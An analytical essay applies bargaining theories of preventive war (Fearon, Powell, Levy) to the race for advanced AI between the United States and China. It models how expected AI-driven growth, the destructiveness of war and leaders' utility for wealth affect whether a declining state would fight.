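# Advanced AI, a richer expected future and the incentive for preventive war

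## The question and the theory of war it rests on

A preventive war is one that a state starts to keep a rival from growing stronger, when the rival is not about to attack. Researchers in international security have begun to ask whether the race to build advanced artificial intelligence could cause one, above all between the United States and China. Much of the concern is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. On some forecasts, a country that had AGI well before anyone else would outgrow its rivals and acquire weapons they could not counter. Some writers expect it to gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to secure its preferred outcomes against all others and to keep that position indefinitely.

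The same forecasts usually predict a much richer world, and people draw two opposite conclusions from this. One is that the prospect of wealth favours peace. If everyone expects to be many times wealthier, both the winner and the loser of a war that wrecks cities, power grids and chip plants would lose far more than in earlier wars. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued along these lines that the prospect of abundance should favour cooperation. The other is that a richer future widens the gap between dominating and being dominated. Control over an economy ten times the size of today's is a bigger prize, and a subordinate state forgoes more, so leaders who expect to fall behind have more reason to fight before they do.

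Both effects can operate at once, and general reasoning cannot establish which is larger. That depends on how much a war would destroy, how far power would shift without one, and how leaders weigh the future against the present. Political scientists worked out how these factors interact well before anyone applied their theory to AI.

### Prevention and preemption

The political scientist Jack Levy (2011), in *Preventive War*, defines preventive war as a strategy of using military force to forestall an adverse shift in power between two states, on the logic of "better now than later". Preemption differs in that a state's leaders expect an imminent attack and want the advantage of striking first. In Levy's account, preemptors do not want a war but think they have no choice, while preventers want one now to avoid the risk of a worse one later.

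The usual example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Egyptian divisions had massed in Sinai, and Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, though historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack. Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 had a strong preventive motive. Levy recounts that Japanese leaders feared what Russia would be able to do once it had completed the Trans-Siberian Railway, expanded its Far Eastern fleet and fortified Port Arthur.

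The distinction matters legally because a preemptive war may be lawful and a merely preventive one usually is not, as the political scientist Karl Mueller points out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Writers on AI do not always observe the distinction. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, for instance, uses "pre-emptive war" for an attack meant to keep an adversary from ever reaching superintelligence, which is prevention in Levy's sense.

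Levy reserves the term preventive war for forceful military responses. Mueller's "preventive attacks" on AI development are a broader category that includes cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as well as missile strikes. The term preventive action covers both preventive war and lesser measures with the same aim. The distinction matters for any estimate of risk, because leaders who would never begin a war over a data centre might still order its sabotage.

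### Why a costly war is a puzzle

The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) showed that explaining a war between rational states requires finding what stopped them from settling. Both sides know beforehand that they will lose something by fighting. Whatever division of territory, money or influence they expect the war to produce, they would both do better to agree to that division without fighting. Many scholars had long thought it enough that leaders who go to war often expect to gain from it, but that expectation doesn't explain why the two sides failed to settle.

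In Fearon's illustration, two sides can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each side on average, which is half of $100 minus the $20. Neither will accept less than that in a settlement, but any split that gives each side between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting.

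This set of deals is the bargaining range. It is $40 wide because the two sides would together waste $40 by fighting. That $40 is the bargaining surplus, the amount they save by settling and can divide between them. A change in the odds moves the range but doesn't close it. If one side had an 80% chance of winning, a fight would be worth $60 to it and nothing to its opponent, so both would still do better with any split that gave the stronger side between $60 and $100. The weaker side would get a bad deal, but it would have no reason to fight over it.

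The result rests on three assumptions. First, each side must have a true probability of winning, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, the thing in dispute must be divisible, or the parties must be able to make it so with money, concessions on other issues or even a lottery. Third, leaders must not be risk-seeking, so they must like getting half for certain at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon thinks few leaders have violated this last condition, though Hitler may have. Levy is less sure that it holds for leaders of declining states, and cites evidence that people take larger risks when facing losses.

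A larger prize does not close the range either. If the prize is $1,000 and fighting still costs each side $20, the range runs from $480 to $520. That is as wide as before in dollars but only 4 percent of the prize, so a small disagreement about the odds could eliminate it. If fighting instead costs each side a fifth of the prize, as in the original example, the range runs from $300 to $700, the same share of the prize as before. In both cases, both sides would do better with some deal than with war. A richer future therefore cannot make war rational just by raising what the winner gets, unless something also blocks a settlement.

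### Why settlements fail

Fearon finds two obstacles convincing. (He allows a third in principle, disputes over things that nobody can divide, but thinks that such cases usually have other causes.)

The first obstacle is private information. Leaders know things about their own forces and resolve that the other side does not, and they have reasons to exaggerate some of them and hide others. If both sides in the $100 example felt certain of victory, each would hold out for $80 and no split could satisfy both. Something similar happened in 1904, when Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at even. Japan had much better intelligence about the regional balance of forces, but it could not convince the Russians without revealing how it planned to fight. AI could make this problem worse. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to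 war* points out that satellite images allow a fair estimate of a rival's computing capacity, but that it is far harder to learn from a distance which algorithms the rival is running.

The second obstacle is a commitment problem. A settlement that both sides prefer to war fails because the side that grows stronger cannot bind itself to keep it. Preventive war arises from this problem, as a longer version of the example shows. Suppose the $100 arrives every year for ten years, and a single war, costing each side $20, decides who receives it for all the years that remain. The odds are even this year, but from next year on the rising side would win nine times out of ten.

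An even split every year would bring each side $500, more than the $480 either could expect from fighting now. But the rising side has no reason to honour that split after the first year. By then the declining side could expect only $70 from a war over the remaining nine years, so the rising side would need to offer it only slightly more than that. Even if the rising side hands over the entire $100 this year, the declining side can count on only about $170 from peace, compared with $480 from war. So it attacks, although both sides would have preferred the even split.

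This explanation of war doesn't require misjudgment or unusual greed. The two sides agree about their relative strength, both now and later. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown, not because it fears a later attack. Levy includes a broader set of fears, among them the risk of a war under worse circumstances and the loss of bargaining leverage.

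Fearon's historical example is the outbreak of war in 1914. German leaders saw Russian military power growing, and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans, where its support for Slav nationalism threatened to break up their empire. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but Austria could not have trusted the promise, because Russian leaders would have been tempted to pursue a more aggressive policy once Russia was stronger, and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon does not think the preventive motive alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and the preventive motive made them more willing to risk that it would not.

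The wider record is mixed. The historian A. J. P. Taylor held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but Levy can think of no war for which the preventive motive was a sufficient cause. Some large shifts in power also passed without war. Britain, for example, did not fight the United States as it rose to primacy at the end of the nineteenth century. A preventive motive probably raises the chance of war in combination with other causes.

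It also has remedies, at least in theory. A rising state can avoid becoming a target by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. Fearon sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a power that gained territory allowed its rivals matching gains. This remedy may be harder to apply with AI, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage would by definition face nobody able to punish it for breaking its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could still make a promise of restraint credible. It finds this hard if adversaries are confident that they would otherwise be trampled, and more workable if they are only worried about it.

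### Two motives for prevention over AI

Leaders might take preventive action over AI to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly on the most advanced systems, or to keep a monopoly they already have. Mueller describes both motives, and most public discussion has concentrated on the first.

That first motive faces practical difficulties. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold of progress at which to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it, which might lower the risk of preventive war, though it also leaves them unprepared for other dangers. Mueller suggests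 that Chinese leaders might also be content to follow closely behind American developers, expecting China to make better use of the technology.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms, but higher when a state is trying to preserve its own AGI monopoly than when it is trying to prevent a rival's. This fits Levy's rule that the motive for preventive war grows with the chance of winning now and shrinks with the expected cost, since a state that already has AGI might expect to fight on better terms than one without it. In the nearest precedent, however, the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it.

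### What the calculation needs

Whether a richer future makes preventive war more or less attractive depends mainly on four quantities. The power shift (Δ) is the rise in a rival's chance of winning a war, and so in the share it can demand, if its opponent does nothing now. In the ten-year example, the rising side's chance goes from 50% to 90%, so Δ is 0.4. Levy expects the preventive motive to be stronger when the shift is large and when leaders think it is permanent, and perhaps also when it is fast, because a fast shift leaves less time to find allies or build up arms.

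Scholars disagree about how large a shift in power AI could cause. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon expects little shift between nuclear powers, because even a state with AGI could not be confident of disarming a well-prepared nuclear opponent or of blocking every means of delivering a bomb. He therefore thinks a much richer state still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. A serious crisis between them would resemble an auction, with each side bidding by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and Fearon notes that such a war becomes more likely the more both sides care about what is at stake. Valuable stakes could therefore be dangerous even if the balance of power hardly changes. Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so the expectation of a shift could provoke an attack even if the shift never comes.

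The share destroyed (d) is the fraction of what is at stake that war destroys. It depends a good deal on the time span. The same $40 of combined costs is 40% of what is at stake if that is $100 for a single year, but only 4% if it is $100 a year for ten years. A war that did lasting damage to the economy would destroy a larger share of the ten-year total, because it would reduce what is available in every later year too.

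The discount factor (δ), between 0 and 1, is the weight a leader gives to next period's value relative to this period's. A leader with a δ of 0.9 treats $100 next year as worth $90 today. Since war brings losses at once and decline brings them later, patient leaders have the stronger preventive motive. Levy notes that elections may shorten the horizons of democratic leaders, who would suffer the political damage from a war now but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors. He also cites evidence that people discount future losses less than future gains, which would give leaders more reason to act against a coming decline.

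The last quantity is the growth multiple (V), which is how many times larger each later period's wealth is than today's. If V were 10, the two sides in the example would be dividing $1,000 a year from the second year on. The declining side would have ten times as much to lose by waiting, and a war that cost each side $20 would be minor by comparison. But a war that destroyed a fixed share of each later year's wealth would also cost ten times as much in those years. Determining which of these changes matters more requires putting V into a condition that another political scientist, Robert Powell, gave for when a shift in power is too large for the two sides to settle peacefully.

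## Multiplying the value of the future in the preventive-war calculation

### What fighting secures and what waiting can bring

The condition comes from Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Powell imagines two states dividing a new "pie" of size 1 every period, like the yearly $100 in the ten-year example but with no final year. With a discount factor of δ, the endless series of pies is worth 1/(1−δ) today, so at δ = 0.9 it is worth 10 pies.

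The two states can split the current pie as they like, but neither can commit to a split of later ones. Either state can also start a war. The winner takes every pie from then on, and the war destroys a fraction d of each. The rising state would win a war fought today with probability p, and one fought in any later period with probability p + Δ.

If the declining state fights now, it wins with probability 1−p and collects what the war has left. Over all periods, fighting is worth

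(1−p)(1−d) / (1−δ).

Suppose the odds today are even (p = 0.5) and war destroys a fifth of everything (d = 0.2). The declining state then gets 0.4 of a pie per period on average, or 4 pies in all.

To prevent the attack, the rising state must offer at least that much. In the current period it can give up the whole pie, but no more, because there is no more to give. For later periods its promises have a limit too. Once it has grown, it could fight and expect (p+Δ)(1−d) per period, so nobody would believe a promise to settle for less. At best, the declining state can count on the remainder, and peace is worth at most

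1 + δ/(1−δ) × [1 − (p+Δ)(1−d)].

If the rising state's chance of winning goes from 50% to 80% (Δ = 0.3), the remainder is 0.36 of a pie per period. Peace is then worth up to 1 + 9 × 0.36 = 4.24 pies, slightly more than the 4 pies from fighting, so the two sides can settle.

Comparing the periods separately makes it easier to see what drives the result. In the current period, peace can give the declining state the whole pie, while fighting gives it (1−p)(1−d). In each later period the advantage of fighting is (1−p)(1−d) minus [1 − (p+Δ)(1−d)], which simplifies to Δ(1−d) − d. The first term is the share of the surviving wealth that the declining state keeps by fighting before the shift, and the second is what the war destroys. The declining state is certain to fight if its later advantage outweighs what it gives up today:

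δ/(1−δ) × [Δ(1−d) − d] > 1 − (1−p)(1−d).

The factor δ/(1−δ) is the weight of all later periods relative to the current one. It is 9 at δ = 0.9 and 99 at δ = 0.99, and it grows without limit as δ approaches 1. The right-hand side can never exceed 1, so a patient enough state will fight whenever Δ(1−d) is greater than d, even slightly, which is the result Powell reports. The power shift therefore has to exceed d/(1−d). This threshold is 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of everything and 50 points if it destroys a third. If war destroys half, no shift is large enough.

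The shift must also be fast. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning climbed from 50% to 80% in ten steps of 3 points. Each step would be far below the 25 points needed, and the rising state could compensate its rival at each one. In a fast shift, the rival needs more compensation than the rising state can give before it becomes strong enough to stop giving it.

Forecasts of a sudden leap in AI combine a large V with a fast shift in power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes an "intelligence explosion" in which superintelligence arrives very quickly and gives one state a decisive advantage. On this account, a slower path to the same V would be less dangerous.

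### When only the future grows

Powell assumes that the pie is the same size in every period. If every pie, including today's, were ten times larger, every term in the comparison would also be ten times larger and the decision would stay the same, as long as war destroys a fixed share of wealth. General prosperity therefore has no effect on this calculation.

Forecasts about AI describe something else, a future much richer than the present. The growth multiple V represents this by enlarging every pie except the current one. It does not appear in Powell's paper. The following condition is a calculation made here from Powell's set-up, and it differs from the earlier one only in the factor V:

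V × δ/(1−δ) × [Δ(1−d) − d] > 1 − (1−p)(1−d).

The table compares fighting with the best credible peace for p = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.3. Values are in multiples of today's pie.

| Share destroyed (d) | Growth multiple (V) | Fighting now | Best credible peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 4.0 | 4.24 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 7.6 | 7.48 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 36.4 | 33.4 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 3.75 | 4.6 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 7.13 | 8.2 |
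| 0.25 | 10 | 34.1 | 37.0 |

When war destroys a fifth of everything, the bracket equals 0.04 and the right-hand side equals 0.6, so war becomes certain once V passes about 1.67. When war destroys a quarter, the bracket is −0.025, so war doesn't occur at any value of V, and a larger V only increases the advantage of peace.

The small difference in d matters so much because the sign of the bracket depends only on Δ and d. V multiplies the bracket, so a richer future magnifies whichever side the bracket already favours. The argument that abundance gives states too much to lose in a war and the argument that it makes dominance more valuable both describe real effects, but V increases the two in the same proportion.

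At d = 0.2 and V = 1, the two sides can still settle even though the bracket is positive. The declining state would get 0.04 of a pie less from peace than from fighting in every later period, but the rising state can make up for this by handing over all of today's pie. At V = 10, the later loss is ten times larger, but today's pie is the same size. Its share of the total value falls from a tenth to about a ninetieth, which is far too small to compensate the declining state.

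A large V therefore has the same effect as greater patience. A leader with a δ of 0.9 who expects later wealth to be ten times today's gives the future a weight of 90, as does a leader with a δ of about 0.989 who expects no growth. Short horizons, such as those of elected leaders, protect less against preventive war when expected growth is large.

With these numbers, V changes the outcome only if war destroys between about 18% and 23% of everything. Below that range the declining state fights even without growth, and above it the state does not fight at any V. Within the range, the V needed for war rises steeply, from 4.8 if war destroys 22% to 68 if it destroys 23%. The range is much wider if leaders are impatient and care little about later periods. At a δ of 0.5, the declining state would accept a settlement at V = 1 even if war destroyed nothing, so growth could lead it to fight at any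 d from zero to 23%.

### How much the rising state can pay today

A later chapter by Powell, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, treats the size of today's pie as the critical constraint. In that model the pie varies at random from period to period, as a country's income does between good and bad years. War is more likely when the current pie is small compared with what the declining side will later lose from the power shift. Powell calls this a kind of "liquidity constraint". The rising side will have plenty to share in the future but cannot transfer any of that now.

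A bad year raises V just as an expected boom does. V doubles if today's wealth halves while later wealth stays the same, or if later wealth doubles while today's stays the same.

Anything that lets the rising side pay more today eases the constraint, and Powell mentions borrowing and foreign aid. A state that expected great wealth from AI might borrow against it and pay its rival before the shift in power. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) cites work by Krainin and colleagues which finds that access to capital markets can solve the commitment problem. But the state would have to borrow enormous sums, and lenders would need confidence that it would repay them once it had a decisive strategic advantage.

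The calculation so far also generously assumes that in later periods the declining state gets everything beyond what the rising state needs to prefer peace, including the whole bargaining surplus. In Powell's 2006 model, this happens because the declining state proposes every division and the rising state accepts anything at least as good as war.

In Fearon's model and in Powell's later chapter, the rising side makes the offers. Once it has grown, it concedes only what the declining side could get by fighting at worse odds, as in the ten-year example. Putting V into this version gives a different condition for war:

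V × δ/(1−δ) × Δ(1−d) > 1 − (1−p)(1−d).

The left-hand side no longer includes the "− d". The declining state can no longer hope to share what peace would save from destruction, so avoiding that destruction is no longer a reason to wait. The destructiveness of war still lowers what the state could win now, but it also lowers what its rival will concede later. As a result, a large enough V leads to war at any d short of total destruction. If the shift is only 5 percentage points and war destroys a quarter of everything, the declining state fights once V passes about 1.85. In the more generous version, the same shift would never lead to war.

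The reassuring result at d = 0.25 therefore depends on the rising state sharing the gains from peace after it no longer has to. If the declining state expects its rival to take all the gains, a richer future favours war over a much wider range. The inequality with the "− d" is more reliable for identifying when war is certain, since it holds even if the rising state makes the best credible offer, but it is a poor guide to when peace is safe.

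### Costs that do not grow with the future

The calculation so far assumes that war destroys a fixed fraction of every pie, so the cost of war grows with V. If the cost is a fixed sum instead, as in Fearon's 1995 model, it shrinks relative to V as V grows. In that model the declining state, B, attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1−δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, c is B's cost of war, and δ is the discount factor. As leaders become more patient, δ approaches 1 and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the cost matters less and less.

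Powell noticed how much depends on this assumption. In another of Fearon's models, two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of military strength. If gaining a ridge or mountain pass would suddenly make a state even slightly stronger, patient states may go to war over it. Powell points out that this happens because a one-off cost becomes negligible beside an endless flow of benefits. When he assumes instead that war destroys a fraction d of the benefits, the jump in strength must be at least d/(1−d) for war to occur. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, for example, the jump must be at least a quarter.

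Growth has the same effect as patience here. If war costs each state a one-time sum of 1.25 of today's pies, then with the table's numbers the combined cost is 2.5 pies, a quarter of the total when nothing grows. War becomes certain once V passes about 1.07, even if the declining state receives the best credible offer. When the cost was instead a quarter of every later pie, no value of V could lead to war. The two wars do equal damage relative to today's wealth, but at V = 10 the fixed cost is less than 3% of what is at stake.

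Most wars would impose both kinds of cost. The cost of replacing wrecked factories and power stations need not depend on how rich the world would have become, but the cost of growth lost through war rises with V. A leader who expects to rebuild from a much larger economy might count only the first kind, and would then see less and less reason for restraint as the forecasts improved.

Liu and Wen build a model of preventive trade war with one-time costs. The rising power can remove a trade barrier, which enlarges the market that both sides divide. If war comes first, the barrier stays permanently and the winner takes over a smaller market. The rising power can therefore preserve the peace by keeping the barrier until the shift in power is over and then removing it, because the delay reduces what the declining power could win by fighting early. Liu and Wen call this an "inefficient peace" because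 both sides forgo some trade to get it.

The paper applies the model to relations between the United States and China. Barriers limited the value of the shared market until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The paper argues that the larger market and faster power shift that followed gave the United States more reason to start the trade war of 2018. The case illustrates the mechanism but does not isolate the effect of the larger market, because the paper also says that the power shift was growing and the cost of conflict was falling. Either change would have made a trade war more likely even if the market had stayed the same size.

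The model suggests that a single V combines two kinds of wealth from AI that have opposite effects on the incentive for war. Wealth that a victor could seize makes an early war more attractive, while wealth that would appear only if peace lasted makes it less attractive, because the declining state would lose the chance of it by fighting. A rising state might have reason to delay some of its growth until its rival could no longer profit from attacking.

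### The same problem in theories of civil war

Economists met a version of this problem when they tried to explain why civil war is more common in poor countries. A common explanation was that people there have little to lose by fighting, but they also have less to gain, because there is less to seize. *Mutual Fears and Civil War*, by Padró i Miquel and Chassang, notes that in the standard models of theft and defence, a richer country does not usually devote less effort to fighting. When incomes are higher, people give up more earnings to fight, but what they could take is also worth more.

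They add that in the bargaining models of Fearon and Powell, a bigger prize gives more incentive to fight. That is true when the cost of war is a fixed sum, as in Fearon's model, but not in Powell's 2006 model, where war destroys a share of the prize and the two effects of general wealth cancel out.

In the model in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's *Economic Shocks and Civil War* (2009), permanent poverty does not by itself make a country more prone to civil war, because it lowers what a group gives up by fighting and what it gains by winning in the same proportion. A sudden fall in income does make war more likely. A group that fights during a bad year gives up little, because there is little to earn or share that year, while the value of controlling the country afterwards hardly changes. The incentive to fight therefore depends on the ratio of later wealth to today's, not on the general level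 of wealth.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel then add imperfect private information about the state of the economy and find that it increases the danger of fighting. Each side has to guess whether the other thinks times are bad enough to attack, and their fear of each other can itself provoke fighting. Leaders might have a similar problem if they had to guess how large a V their rivals expected from AI, although Chassang and Padró i Miquel do not apply their model to international war.

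Their finding is theoretical, and data on income and conflict are needed to show how much it explains in practice. People also experience a recession differently from an expected boom, even if both raise V by the same amount. Powell's condition doesn't include the possible effects on recruitment. People short of food or wages may be easier to recruit as fighters, while people who expect to become rich may be harder to recruit.

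### Limits of the model

Powell treats each state as a single actor, but if that assumption is dropped, war can occur where two unified states would have settled. In one extension, a faction holds power in one of the two states and chooses between war and a settlement. Suppose it has an even chance of staying in power if it settles and a 90% chance if it fights and wins, and that the faction out of power gets a tenth of the state's resources. If each state is equally likely to win and war would destroy a fifth of the pie, the ruling faction would need about 66% of the pie to accept a settlement, but the other state would fight rather than concede more than 60%. War follows even though the balance of power between the two states never changes. Multiplying the pie would not prevent this, because both percentages would stay the same.

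Powell also assumes complete information, meaning that both sides know p, Δ, d and δ. He does this to isolate the commitment problem and does not suggest that real leaders know this much. With AI, even the direction of Δ would be uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports fears that AI could find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence possible, but adds that other analysts are less worried. Leaders who disagreed about this could go to war even if the true Δ were too small to justify it, or fail to notice a shift that was large enough.

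The assumption that war settles matters for good increases the value of fighting. A war that only delayed a rival's AI programme for a few years would secure a larger share of the benefits only for those years, after which the rising state could demand its full share again. Total victory is also hard to imagine between states with nuclear weapons. Other actors could change the result in either direction. Powell notes that a third party's realignment could greatly affect the balance of power between two rivals.

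Peace costs nothing in the basic model, but real states have to pay for deterrence every year. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of keeping ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell treats the cost of deterrence as a separate reason for war, since a state that eliminates its rival can stop paying to deter it. If military spending rose in line with national wealth, this saving would also grow with V.

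Powell writes that models like these are too general for serious calibration. He also acknowledges that the shift they require looks suspiciously large, because a state that sees its position weakening can usually offset part of the decline by spending more on arms. The thresholds of 1.67 and 23% illustrate how the quantities interact and are not estimates for the United States and China.

Finally, both states in the model are risk-neutral, so they value a pie ten times as large exactly ten times as much. Few people value money this way, and leaders of a country that already expected to be rich might care much less about getting even richer. V in the condition therefore has to measure how much more leaders value the future, which could be far less than the growth in wealth.

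## How much more leaders want when they already expect plenty

An extra $100,000 a year transforms the life of someone who earns $100,000 and hardly affects someone who earns $100 million. Economists call the value a person places on an outcome its utility, and say wealth has diminishing returns when each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. Drexler's argument that abundance should favour cooperation depends on this idea.

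### Drexler's thousandfold argument

In the conference talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) imagines two parties that each hold half of all resources. If the total grows by half and one party takes 90% of it, the other's holdings fall from 50% to 15% of the original total, which gives it a strong reason to resist. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, the same split leaves that party with 200 times what it held before, so even a very unequal division would make both sides far richer.

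The greedy party would also gain little utility by taking 90% rather than half, and the attempt would provoke a conflict in which it could lose everything. Drexler therefore argues that the best aim is a division that looks reasonably fair to everyone. He calls such futures "Paretotopian", after "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that benefits someone and harms nobody. He expects that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would come to look absurd.

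In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) apply the same reasoning to the United States and China, arguing that a smaller share of an enormous total could be worth more to either country than it could expect from trying to win. They add that a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of controlling everything. With linear utility the two would be worth the same, so this preference also depends on diminishing returns.

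Drexler's essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, published in August 2024, makes a concession about the mathematics. Both the talk and the essay use logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of wealth is worth the same, so going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. The step from 50% to 90% of the total is likewise worth as much in a rich world as in a poor one.

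Drexler replies that most people would care far more about the first doubling than the second, because they judge both from their current position. The argument therefore holds only if leaders judge the choice from today's position and face it as one large step. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's later summary of this work, repeats this condition.

It makes a large difference whether a leader compares seizing a larger share with all the expected growth or only with the next stage of it. If wealth is valued by its natural logarithm, a thousandfold increase is worth 6.9 units, and moving from half the total to 90% adds another 0.59, less than a tenth as much. But if the same growth came as ten separate doublings, each would be worth only 0.69, slightly more than the gain from taking 90%. A leader who already counted on the growth might judge the choice from that expected wealth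 rather than from today's position.

Even for one large step, the comparison matters only if fighting puts the growth at risk, because a leader who was sure of the 6.9 units with or without a war would have no reason to turn down another 0.59.

### Linear, logarithmic and bounded utility

Economists measure how fast the returns to wealth diminish with an index of relative risk aversion, usually written γ. At γ = 0 utility is linear, so twice the wealth is worth twice as much. At γ = 1 it is logarithmic. Above 1 it is bounded, approaching a ceiling as wealth increases. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis that assume a γ of 1.4, though that figure may not describe leaders choosing between peace and war.

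The index also gives a correction to the growth multiple V. If growth raises every later outcome, including defeat, in the same proportion, it multiplies the utility differences between them by V^(1−γ). For thousandfold growth, this factor is 1,000 with linear utility, 1 with logarithmic utility and about 0.06 when γ is 1.4.

Growth therefore strengthens the preventive motive in Powell's condition only if γ is below 1. With logarithmic utility, growth has no effect, as if V were still 1. With bounded utility, it favours peace, because the later effects of a power shift count for less relative to what the rising state can hand over today.

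Nobody knows which γ would fit leaders in a much richer world. Growth creates new goods, and some could be very valuable, such as the far longer lives that superintelligence might make possible. One contributor to the forum discussion *agi cannot be predicted from real interest rates* thinks that new goods have historically slowed the fall in the value of extra consumption but not reversed it, and expects the same if AI accelerates growth.

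People could also have wants that wealth never satisfies. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* raises the possibility that, after superintelligence arrives, many groups will value each additional unit of resources as much as the last, because they will already have satisfied their other preferences. According to the paper, mutually beneficial trade is much less likely between such groups.

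A companion piece, Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, is more hopeful. In its example, people value a shared good only a thousandth as much as a private one but get a million times as much of it by pooling their resources, so each ends up a thousand times better off. Rival governments could benefit this way only if they both valued some such good.

### A choice between sharing and fighting

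A simple gamble shows when abundance deters a war of greed. Two states each hold half of today's wealth and expect the total to grow V times. They can share it equally, or one of them can fight for 90%. Suppose at first that war destroys nothing and that the loser keeps the other 10%. With logarithmic utility, fighting is better if its chance of winning, p, satisfies

p × ln(0.9V) + (1−p) × ln(0.1V) > ln(0.5V).

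V adds the same amount to both sides of the inequality and cancels out. This leaves p > ln 5 / ln 9, or about 73%, whether the world stays as it is or grows a thousandfold. If war also destroyed a fifth of whatever each side ended up with, the required chance would be 83%, again at any scale.

The result changes if the loser does not share in the growth. Suppose defeat leaves it with half of today's wealth, however rich the world becomes. The chance of winning needed to justify fighting is then ln(2V) / ln(3.6V), which is about 54% without growth and 93% with thousandfold growth. The table gives the required chance for different kinds of utility, assuming no destruction.

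| Utility | Loser keeps 10% of the total, any V | Loser falls to half of today's wealth, V = 1 | Same, V = 10 | Same, V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (γ = 0) | 50% | 38% | 54% | 56% |
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | 73% | 54% | 84% | 93% |
| Bounded (γ = 1.4) | 81% | 60% | 92% | 99% |

How much growth deters war thus depends on what the loser gets. If the loser's share grows with everything else, the chance of winning that a leader requires stays the same, even with bounded utility. A very rich leader with bounded utility cares less about increasing a 50% share to 90%, but also cares less, by the same factor, about falling to 10%. If the loser misses the growth altogether, growth deters war strongly, and most of the effect is already present at tenfold growth. The effect is weak only for leaders with linear utility, who would still accept odds slightly better than even.

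In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler assumes that defeat would be very bad, giving each state 95 points for sharing, 100 for winning and −100 for losing. A state would then need a 97.5% chance of winning to prefer a bid for domination to secure cooperation. Drexler adds in a note that the small gap between 95 and 100 reflects only material welfare, and may undervalue the pleasure of crushing an adversary or recovering sacred national soil. If winning were worth 200 points, a 65% chance would be enough.

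Defeat might also be quite comfortable. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020, first version 2016), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn point out that great wealth could almost fully satisfy many values at a tiny cost. If the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of its output would pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. An extremely rich state could give the whole world an excellent quality of life with 0.1% of its income, so whether it was generous at all would matter much more than how generous it was. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity".

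In the gamble, if the winner gave the loser 0.1% of a total a thousand times larger than today's, the loser would be twice as rich as it is now. A leader with logarithmic utility would still want a 91% chance of winning before giving up an equal share, because 0.1% is a tiny fraction of 50%. The gift would matter much more to a leader who wanted only a good standard of living for the population, and who would therefore have little to fear from defeat or to gain from victory.

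### When keeping the peace could also mean losing

So far, a state that doesn't fight is sure of its half. But leaders who consider preventive war fear losing that half if they wait. Suppose that, without a war, the rival has a 50% chance of dominating the state and reducing it to half its present wealth. Otherwise the two share equally. A war now would destroy a fifth of everything. If the state won, it would keep an equal share of what was left, and if it lost, it would fall to the same low level.

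With logarithmic utility, growth now makes war more attractive. The state needs about a 74% chance of winning to prefer war without growth (V = 1), but only about 52% with thousandfold growth (V = 1,000). Losing a fifth of its wealth to the war lowers its utility by 0.22 units at any scale. Growth raises the value of avoiding domination from 0.69 to 7.6 units, so the war's destruction matters less by comparison.

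Growth also makes smaller risks seem worth acting on. Suppose a preventive action were certain to work but cost the state a fifth of its wealth. Without growth, the state would act only if its risk of domination were above 32%, but with thousandfold growth, a risk of 3% would be enough. Real preventive action is never certain to work, and a failed attempt could bring about the defeat it was meant to avoid. As V grows, the decision depends almost entirely on whether fighting or waiting is more likely to leave the state at the bottom.

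The same prospect of wealth can therefore restrain a state that feels secure and alarm one that doesn't. Both effects depend on the dominated state missing out on the growth. If it kept a tenth of the total instead, V would cancel out here too, and growth would affect neither decision.

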